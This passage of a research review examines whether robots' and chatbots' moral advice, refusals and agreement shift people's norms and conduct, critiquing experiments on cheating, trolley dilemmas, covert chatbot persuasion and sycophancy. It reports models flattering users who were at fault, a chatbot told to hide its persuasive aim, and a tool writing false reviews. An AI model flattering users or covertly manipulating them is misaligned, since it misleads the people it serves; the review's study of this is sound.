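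The team then repeated the game with 663 people and added a human adviser. This time they recorded each person's actual throw, so they could identify individual cheats. None of the robot's advice reduced cheating. Of the three kinds of human advice, only the role advice worked. It cut the odds of cheating to 0.38 times those in the control group, but the result was only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.95. The researchers would have to compare the human and robot effects directly to show that they differ, because finding a significant effect for one and not the other isn't enough. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people respond better to this kind of advice from a person than from a robot.

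Across three later studies with 1,693 people, Kim, Wen and colleagues found no evidence that a robot's moral advice deterred cheating, even when they introduced the robot as having moral capacity. Small samples can't explain this null result. Unexpectedly, people who attributed more moral capacity to the robot were more likely to cheat, which the researchers interpret as reactance.

If they are right, that is a problem for the idea that machines influence norms because people see them as moral agents. Jackson and Williams would expect a robot with more apparent moral agency to have more influence, and perhaps it does, but by making people more likely to cheat. The finding is only a correlation, though. People who readily attribute morality to a robot may differ from others in ways that also make them more likely to cheat. Introducing the robot as morally capable didn't make its advice more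 effective, but this doesn't settle whether seeing a robot as moral causes cheating.

A robot's advice might change what people do only if it makes them think for themselves. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reminder mainly helped those who then had to write about it. Nobody in the honesty experiments had to reflect on the advice, and few people who hear a refusal will write about it.

### The same argument from a person

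Leib and colleagues found that people followed a machine's advice about lying as readily as a person's. Research on attitudes gives more reason to think the source matters. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked people to judge a human or robot assistant who advises a repairman in a life-and-death dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 7, moral trust (how ethical and sincere the assistant seemed) averaged 4.5 for the human and 3.7 for the robot. But people thought the robot was about as capable and reliable as the human.

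This gap may be an underestimate. Of the people who read about a robot, 39% rejected the idea that it could deserve blame. Starr and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, so the ratings come only from people who were willing to treat the robot as a moral agent.

If people trust a machine's competence more than its sincerity, they should accept its factual arguments more readily than its moral ones. Chatterjee and Dalman (2025), in *Economic vs. Moral*, report this pattern for short trades, which many people find morally questionable. People found moral arguments for the trades persuasive from human advisers and economic arguments persuasive from algorithms. Similarly, in an experiment on Fair Trade appeals, the same moral arguments were less persuasive from chatbots than from humans.

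On other topics, being seen as a machine can make a speaker more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were chatting with another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI either had fixed opinions or had none.

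Someone who thinks this about a chatbot that refuses on moral grounds might not bother to argue and so take in the point, as Tomaino's participants did. Or she might dismiss the objection because a speaker without opinions can't disapprove of anything. Dismissal seems more likely with moral claims, because they depend more than claims about exercise do on the speaker meaning them. People may become more open to machines' moral views with experience. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people feel more positively about an AI's ethical advice once they have seen how good it can be.

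The wording can also reverse a comparison between humans and machines. Chicago Booth's *Who’s asking?* summarises an experiment in which 345 people read a charity appeal and said how many of 100 tokens they would donate. Everyone knew whether the fundraiser was a human or an AI.

| Fundraiser | First-person appeal | Third-person appeal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human | 50.2 | 74.7 |

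Researchers who tested only first-person appeals would have concluded that AI fundraisers are much more persuasive, and those who tested only third-person appeals the opposite. The Fair Trade and short-trade results could depend on wording in the same way.

Machines can persuade people to give real money, as well as to say they intend to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI systems were nearly three times as effective at raising donations to Save the Children. This is the clearest evidence that a machine can get people to do something good at their own expense, and it rules out the view that people ignore machines on moral matters.

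This result doesn't contradict the experiments on honesty, because the machines did very different things. A robot that says cheating is wrong gives people one sentence they have heard before. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in their experiments to how quickly it produces large amounts of information. When they limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached human experts could match it. The canvassers and the AI were also asking people to do something generous, not to stop doing something profitable.

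Most refusals give only a short reason, so they are more like the robot's sentence than the fundraising conversation. A chatbot might have much more influence if the café owner argued with it and it replied with facts, for example about how customers react when they discover fake reviews. But people who expect arguing with an AI to be pointless will rarely start.

### Changing an act without changing a norm

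A machine can change what people do without changing their norms. Someone might spare the red tower and still see nothing wrong with knocking over a robot's cans, or donate to Save the Children after a persuasive chat and keep the same view of how much people ought to give. Focus theory implies that reminding people of a norm they already hold can also change their behavior without changing the norm.

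People can also hold a norm and break it. In the die experiment, participants who had read advice to be honest rated the appropriateness of inflating the number at only 26 out of 100, but as a group they still inflated their reports. A refusal could in principle make the café owner think worse of fake reviews without changing how many she posts while business is slow.

Researchers could distinguish a changed norm from a response to the moment by testing people again later, in a different setting and without the original machine. Participants who spared the tower could return a week later and meet a silent robot beside something it had made. Die players could return for a quiz that they mark themselves, with a payment for each correct answer. If a protest or a piece of advice had changed a norm, some of the effect should carry over to the new robot or the quiz. Briggs, Leib, Kim and their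 colleagues all measured conduct only once, in the same session as the machine's words, so their experiments can't make this distinction.

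## The size and duration of shifts caused by chatbot moral argument

Two experiments published in April 2026 retested people two weeks after they had discussed moral questions with a chatbot. The researchers measured judgments, not conduct, and none of their chatbots refused anything. These experiments are still the best evidence that a machine can change what people think is right for longer than a single sitting. Both used long conversations, but most refusals are only a sentence or two, so it also matters whether short advice has any effect.

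### Advice on the trolley problem

Short advice from a chatbot does affect people's moral judgments, at least about the trolley problem. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them with a version of the trolley problem. In the *switch* version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *bridge* version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the stranger.

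Advice shifted judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority judgment. Krügel and colleagues later reported that 63% approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT advised the sacrifice, and 25% after it advised against it. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. If the two groups were equally large and nobody reacted against the advice, a gap of 38 points means that ChatGPT changed only 19% of people's answers, so the other 81% could truthfully deny its influence. The 20% who said they would have answered differently provide better evidence that people misjudged the influence. If these were the people the advice had swayed, reversing their answers should have closed the gap between the groups. With ChatGPT's advice,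 the gap didn't shrink at all. Researchers therefore can't find out just by asking people whether a refusal changed their minds.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it means the results describe attentive readers, and many people probably skim a refusal.

The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice to push, the advice against pushing, or both changed people's judgments. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that 22.5% of 111 Japanese people who received no advice approved of pushing the stranger. If Americans start from a similar figure, ChatGPT's advice against pushing had no effect, and nearly the whole gap came from its advice to push. That would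 match the die game, in which advice to lie had a clear effect but advice to be honest had none.

But the comparison is shaky. When Ikeda gave advice to a further 1,814 people, it shifted judgments in the switch version but made no significant difference in the bridge version, where the American effect was largest. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found the opposite asymmetry across nine dilemmas of this kind, with advice to respect a moral rule reliably changing people's choices and advice to pursue the best outcome having little effect. The trolley experiments don't settle whether a machine's advice has more influence when it forbids an action or when it permits one.

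### Whether the reasons matter

Krügel and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's arguments had caused the effect by showing 1,269 people either a full answer or only the sentence that gave the advice. They used one answer for the sacrifice and one against. The table gives the share who approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice from ChatGPT.

| ChatGPT's advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
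|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one to save five | 70% | 77% |
| Don't | 27% | 23% |

Participants were at least as likely to follow a single sentence of advice without reasons as a full answer with reasons. They did notice the reasons, since they rated the reasoned advice as more plausible (4.0 against 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 6).

Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a moral dilemma take any advice as a way out and justify it to themselves afterwards. Among participants who followed reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to their adviser than those who thought it came from a moral adviser. Yet they found the identical text more plausible, as though making up for the lower authority. A later version of the paper, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape from a dilemma.

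If this explanation is right, the result may not extend to refusals. The café owner knows what she wants and is being refused it, rather than agonising over two terrible options.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found much the same with everyday choices. In one of its dilemmas, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. The 663 participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one, talked with a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems, and then answered again after it recommended the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons with the recommendation. A second group read a neutral summary of the situation, which made the recommendation equally long without adding reasons. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops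 might become sentient and feel underappreciated.

The recommendation without reasons moved answers 7 points towards selfishness, and adding sensible reasons had no significant further effect. The absurd reasons moved answers 7 points away from selfishness. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's moral advice unless something in it looks obviously wrong.

This suggests that a refusal saying only "fake reviews are wrong" could influence the café owner about as much as one that includes a paragraph on consumer trust. It also suggests that an absurd reason could be worse than none. If the chatbot told her that it couldn't assist with a cyberattack, she might become more comfortable with her plan. The researchers hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, though, so another experiment should confirm that result before anyone relies on it.

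A chatbot may influence people even if they have a low opinion of it. In an earlier experiment with 490 people, Landes and colleagues had AdviceAI answer participants' own questions either well or ridiculously. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People who got ridiculous answers trusted AdviceAI far less, but its later advice on the laptop dilemma or a similar one influenced them just as much. So refusals might influence people despite irritating them.

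The same experiment offers evidence on whether strict advice is weaker than permissive advice. By the published regression coefficients, selfish advice moved people about 18 points, and unselfish advice moved them 6 to 11. But strict advice had less room to move people, as in the die game. If participants started at a similar point to those in the 663-person experiment, they were about 25 points from the unselfish end of the scale and 75 from the selfish end. In that case, selfish advice moved them about a quarter of the available distance, and unselfish advice moved them at least as large a share.

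### Separating rules from outcomes

All of these experiments tested people immediately after the advice. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations and measured whether the effects lasted. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from whatever produces the most overall well-being (utilitarianism).

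A single trolley problem can't show which kind of reasoning someone uses. A person who approves of pushing the stranger may care a great deal about the five lives, or may just not mind pushing people. The researchers therefore used *process dissociation*, a method that Conway and Gawronski adapted to moral dilemmas in 2013, which requires two kinds of dilemma. In an *incongruent* dilemma, a harmful act does more good than harm, such as hurting a prisoner to find a bomb in a crowded station, so judging by rules and judging by outcomes favour different answers. In a *congruent* dilemma, a similar act does too little good to be worth it, such as hurting the prisoner to find a stolen bicycle, so both favour rejecting it.

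The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability *U*. When outcomes don't decide the matter, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*. Someone can then reject the harm in a congruent dilemma for either reason, but in an incongruent one only on principle:

share of congruent harms rejected = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

share of incongruent harms rejected = (1 − *U*)*D*

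Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a formula for *U*, and rearranging the second gives one for *D*:

*U* = congruent share − incongruent share

*D* = incongruent share / (1 − *U*)

Suppose Anna rejects the harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 3 of 10 incongruent ones. Her outcome score is *U* = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and her rule score is *D* = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Ben also rejects the harm in 3 of the 10 incongruent dilemmas, but in only 5 of the congruent ones. His scores are *U* = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and *D* = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.38. They would look identical on trolley problems alone, but the scores show that Anna cares about both harm and results, while Ben doesn't care very much about either.

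*D* cannot be calculated for a perfect utilitarian, who rejects every congruent harm and no incongruent ones. In that case *U* = 1, and the formula for *D* becomes zero divided by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people across their two studies. If the outcome-based chatbot completely convinced some of them, the results slightly understate its influence.

### Two weeks after the conversation

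In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again alone. The table gives their average scores in standard deviations from the overall average, so scores below that average are negative.

| Score | Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
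|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (*D*) | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules (*D*) | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcomes (*U*) | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcomes (*U*) | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own kind of reasoning. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on rules and 0.98 on outcomes, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were smaller but still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay", which understates the decline, since about 40% of the difference on rules and a quarter of the difference on outcomes had disappeared.

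They also suggest that the shift towards outcomes is more durable, because only the fall in the rule score was statistically significant. But the two falls, 0.23 and 0.16, are too similar to support that conclusion without a direct test of the difference.

A bigger problem is that people saw the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who decided during the conversation that pushing the stranger would be wrong might just remember that decision. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit such memories. Even if it isn't, a person who still gives the new answer has changed their judgment of that case. But the chatbot may not have changed how they reason. New dilemmas at the follow-up would have shown whether it did.

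Of the 160 people who started, 34 didn't finish all three rounds. If people who disliked arguing with a chatbot were more likely to leave, the results come from a group somewhat easier to persuade than the original 160.

Unlike the first study, the second had a control group. Of the study's 274 American participants, some discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and the rest judged them alone. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rules (d = 0.77) and lower on outcomes (d = −0.75). The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome scores (d = 0.67) and left rule scores about the same.

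The cash-box experiment couldn't show whether a robot's refusal made people stricter or only avoided making them more lenient. Here, a machine that argued for moral rules did make people stricter than if it had said nothing. But they were judging imaginary acts, so being strict didn't require them to give up any money or convenience.

### From dilemmas to policies

Participants in the second study also rated 11 new policies that their local government might introduce, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, which reduced their willingness to vote for each of the 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on any of them.

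The reported effects on policy views are *indirect effects*, each the product of two numbers. The rule-based chatbot raised rule scores by 0.63, and people whose rule score was one point higher supported abortion rights about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the two gives the published effect of about −0.5. Only the first number comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. People with high rule scores may oppose abortion because they are religious, for example, and raising someone's rule score through a conversation about trolley problems would not make them religious. To show that the chatbot changed views on abortion, the researchers would have to compare the groups' support for abortion rights directly, but they base their conclusion on the indirect effects.

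The pattern is also suspiciously uniform. People with higher rule scores were less willing to vote for abortion rights and gun restrictions, but also for the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues explain this as reluctance to take responsibility for a change that might be wrong. People who have just rejected one harmful act after another may also get into the habit of saying no. Asking half of the participants whether to *repeal* these policies would help, because people who say no out of habit would then vote to keep them.

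### A chatbot that argues people towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues tested much shorter conversations. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, people talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. The chatbot discussed four of the acts and tried to shift their ratings, but for the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs are better. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

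The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The chatbot's instructions were to use questions and comparisons and never to reveal which side it was arguing for.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and grew.

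A rival explanation is *regression to the mean*. Any rating is partly a matter of chance, and someone who gives an unusually high one will tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody argues with them. Suppose ratings average 5.5 and people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. Those who first answer 7.5 will then answer, on average,

5.5 + 0.8 × (7.5 − 5.5) = 7.1

That is a drop of 0.4 without any persuasion, almost as large as the immediate drop in the experiment. Low ratings drift upwards for the same reason. The chatbot always argued towards the middle, so it pushed people the way their ratings would have drifted anyway.

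Ratings of the acts that people didn't discuss stayed level on average, at 5.4, but this doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because high ratings may have fallen while low ones rose. The study's overall index of persuasion has a similar flaw. For acts that the chatbot argued about, any movement in its direction counts as positive, but for the other acts only a rise does. Suppose one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4. The index averages 0.23 if the chatbot argued for both changes and 0.10 if it didn't discuss those acts, although the ratings are the same.

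Teng and colleagues deal with regression to the mean better in a supplementary analysis, which compares high ratings only with other high ratings and low ratings only with other low ones. Over a five-minute conversation, ratings of the undiscussed acts hardly changed, perhaps because people remembered their earlier answers. Ratings of the discussed acts moved significantly more in both directions, though the difference was barely significant for leniency. The immediate effect therefore seems real.

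The analysis is much less convincing for the two-week effect, because it compares only the second and third ratings. Between those ratings, high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, while those of discussed acts held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But suppose two acts both start at 7.5, and the chatbot argues one of them down to 7.0. Two weeks later, the discussed act is at 6.9, and the undiscussed act has drifted down to 7.0. These ratings fit the reported pattern, but almost nothing is left of the chatbot's effect. To show that the effect lasted, they would need to compare the first and last ratings of discussed and undiscussed acts that started at the same level, and they don't report that comparison.

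Lyu and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigned people to chatbots. It is therefore much better evidence that a shift can last two weeks.

### How large were the effects?

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of up to d = 1.58 immediately and 2.07 after two weeks, though the two-week figure is 2.27 in the body of the paper. These effects would be very large for a few five-minute chats. However, the immediate effect size on their overall index was only 0.18.

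The published effect sizes appear to be mislabelled standard deviations. The paper gives 2.27 as the effect size for an average rise of 1.48 points among 26 people. An effect that large would give a p-value (the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real effect) far below one in a million, but the paper reports 0.008. If 2.27 is instead the standard deviation of people's changes, the p-value is 0.008 after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. The other published values also fit this explanation. Dividing each average change by its standard deviation gives more ordinary effect sizes.

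| Direction of the argument | Measured | Average change | Published d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (26 people) | At once | +1.25 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Stricter (26 people) | Two weeks later | +1.48 | 2.27 | 0.65 |
| More lenient (47 people) | At once | −0.50 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| More lenient (47 people) | Two weeks later | −0.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

The claim that the effects grew depends on the published column. People's changes became more varied over the two weeks, so mistaking the standard deviation for an effect size would make the effect seem to grow. In the recalculated column, the effect of arguing for strictness shrank a little and the effect of arguing for leniency stayed about the same. The same calculation for the overall index gives 0.49 immediately and 0.31 two weeks later. The further movement in the ratings wasn't significant in either direction. All of these figures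 still include the contribution of regression to the mean.

The chatbot had little effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, and the overall difference was gone after two weeks. Someone could come to see nepotism as slightly worse and still do nothing to discourage it.

Teng and colleagues also believe that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that chatted about pets. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it especially convincing. The conclusion also may not apply to refusals, which make the chatbot's position obvious.

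### What carries over to a one-line refusal

In Lyu and colleagues' first study, each person exchanged about 49 messages with a chatbot that kept returning to the same principle. Participants in Hong Kong spent 20 minutes discussing four acts. The café owner, by contrast, reads perhaps two sentences and closes the chat. The trolley and laptop experiments suggest that a bare recommendation can be enough to shift a judgment, but they tested people straight away. There is evidence that long conversations can shift judgments for two weeks, but none on how long the effect of a short statement lasts.

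A shift caused by a chatbot might not last long. Teng and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Huang, Kendrick and Yu that people who adjust their opinions to match other people's keep the adjustment for no more than three days. Learning that a chatbot disapproves of fake reviews seems closer to learning other people's opinions than to having a long discussion. By contrast, Costello and colleagues' conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and Landes and colleagues note that the reduction hadn't changed significantly two months later. Those conversations involved several rounds of argument, and they concerned factual rather than moral questions.

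What people hear afterwards also matters. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets faced an imaginary wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 cadets changed their answers, with about the same share changing in the robot and human groups. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their first answer. These changes all happened in one sitting, and some cadets may just have been cooperating with the exercise. Still, the study suggests that a friend who tells the café owner that everybody does it could quickly undo whatever the refusal achieved.

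The people in most of these experiments also had no stake in the answer. Someone who hears a refusal does have a stake, and has usually made up her mind before asking. Wolff found that people were much less likely to stick to a decision after advice against it, especially in everyday dilemmas, so people who have already decided can still change their minds. But those decisions were hypothetical, and participants had nothing to lose by changing them.

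The closest figure for a bare statement about an everyday matter is the 7-point shift in the laptop experiment, although the advice there was to be selfish. Answers had a standard deviation of about 33 points, so the effect was roughly d = 0.2. If a refusal had an equally large effect in the strict direction, and it faded as fast as the effects in Lyu and colleagues' study, about d = 0.12 to 0.15 would remain after two weeks. The café experiment would need between 700 and 1,100 people in each group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size without adjusting for their earlier ratings.

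## What happens when the machine complies or agrees

The café experiment would compare refusals with an error message. In ordinary use, however, a chatbot that doesn't refuse usually writes the fake reviews, and may add that the owner is right to promote her business. It complies by writing the reviews and approves by encouraging her, and it can do either without the other. Researchers have mostly studied approval in conversations about personal quarrels, and compliance in games where people can cheat for money.

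### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophancy* is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 language models with three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which people had also answered;
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault, all by authors whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong;
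- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

The models sided with the user on 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful acts. Human answers to the requests for advice endorsed what the person was doing 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero and a percentage increase over zero can't be calculated.

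That zero arises because the researchers kept only posts that the forum had condemned. The poster's own friends would surely have taken the poster's side some of the time. Shaoshuai Meng made a similar objection in a letter to *Science*. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the letter and the reply in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Cheng and colleagues answered that no single human baseline is perfect, that they had chosen people with no stake in the quarrel, and that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. The percentages also leave out replies that took no explicit side. On the requests for advice, the typical model took a side only 885 times out of 3,027, although the researchers found the same pattern when they counted the other replies in various ways.

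These results don't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that models failed to comply with 77% of harmful prompts, usually on ethical grounds. The statements in this study only describe what someone has done or might do, without asking for help. A chatbot could therefore refuse to write the café owner's fake reviews but still reassure her when she asks about something else and mentions that she has posted a few.

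### Approval and objection after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts that forum users had condemned. They read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel they had had, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

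The published differences and percentage changes imply roughly these averages:

| Experiment | In the right, after objection | In the right, after approval | Willing to make amends, after objection | Willing to make amends, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" adviser (801 people) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
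| Real quarrel (800 people) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

For real quarrels, the two groups' ratings differed by 1.03 points on being in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points on making amends (0.22 to 0.75). If the groups were equally large, those intervals imply effect sizes of about d = 0.6 and d = 0.26. In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read an objection, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Writing a message is closer to conduct than giving a rating, though nobody would receive these messages.

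Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed author changed these effects. People trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it, but it didn't influence them more. Warnings don't seem to reduce the influence either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study in which 2,800 people discussed a dispute with an agreeable chatbot, some of them under a banner that warned of its sycophancy. The banner changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Cheng and colleagues did find that people who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected. But participants judged its objectivity after reading the reply, so they may have called it objective because they had already accepted its verdict.

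These experiments asked people about their own conduct, whereas the robot studies asked what a machine may do. But each experiment still covered only one act. Someone who decides she was right to leave a friend off a guest list may still think that excluding friends is generally wrong and that her case was an exception. Asking participants to judge a stranger who had done the same thing would show whether the norm itself had changed.

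### Does objection help, or does flattery harm?

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the agreeable chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second chatbot was therefore making moral objections. The results could equally be a benefit of those objections, although news reports presented them as harm done by flattery.

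Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* printed with the paper. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she argues that advice from real people causes friction, which feels unpleasant but teaches us something. She says people who get distorted feedback instead become worse at dealing with others. If she is right, people learn to take responsibility partly because others tell them when they have behaved badly.

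The experiments can't test this kind of learning, because they ended after a single exchange and it would take much longer. Perry also means friction between people. A friend who objects may be hurt or may stop calling, and a chatbot can't give the listener that reason to take an objection seriously.

The objections may also have been wrong. The forum's verdict is some evidence that the people in the imagined quarrels were at fault, but nobody had judged the real quarrels, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. The objecting chatbot condemned everyone's behaviour regardless, so it may have persuaded some participants to apologise for things that weren't their fault.

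Cheng and colleagues concede that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, much as they may take a robot's silence about a sexist remark. If so, a chatbot that avoids taking sides already has some of the effect of one that flatters. Comparing the experiments doesn't supply the missing baseline either, because people with real quarrels differed from people with imagined ones mainly in how right they felt after an objection, but also in how willing they were to make amends after approval.

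Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, those with the agreeable chatbot didn't blame the other person more and considered that person's perspective just as much. In a separate three-week study, users of the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Both results suggest that the chatbot's objections account for at least part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found. However, if people interpret neutrality as approval, the neutral chatbot isn't a clean baseline.

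*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group with no chatbot, which is a cleaner comparison. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision.

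The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Moral decisions showed the same pattern as the others. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from the remaining information.

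Flattery may well do more harm in a quarrel than in a decision about money. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots still mentioned arguments on the other side, while Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot had to treat whatever the user had done as justified. Judging from the three studies, I think objection probably caused a good part of the effect, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers could find out by adding a comparison group of people who spend the same time writing about their quarrel alone.

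Objections seem to have worked better here than advice to be honest did in the die game. Admitting fault on a questionnaire cost people no money, and someone absorbed in her own side of a quarrel may not have thought about the other side. The objecting replies discussed the other person's perspective more often than the approving ones did. An objection that describes a diner who chose the café because of an invented review might therefore influence the café owner more than one that calls fake reviews dishonest.

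### Leaving the cheating to a machine

A machine can make dishonesty easier without approving of it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments on people who let somebody or something else do their cheating. In the first, 597 people had to report ten die rolls and earned one cent per point. An honest player could expect about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would get 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

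- by *rules*, stating which number to report for each possible roll;
- by *examples*, choosing a set of past reports for the machine to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six;
- by a *goal*, setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In a second experiment, 801 people did the same, but those in the machine groups could choose to report for themselves. About half of them delegated, and their results closely matched those of the first experiment.

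| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A machine, instructed by rules | about 75% |
| A machine, instructed by examples | about 50% |
| A machine, given a goal | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine chose the method, but she can hardly deny what she is doing if she writes "if the die shows 1, report 6". A dial setting is also harder to interpret than a false report, since a person may pick a middle setting without knowing what will follow. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

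The café owner who asks for five reviews by invented customers is telling the machine exactly what to do. If she instead tells an AI agent to raise her average rating to 4.8, she sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent. Köbis and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, a review-writing tool that the US Federal Trade Commission acted against in 2024 because it turned users' vague instructions into specific false claims.

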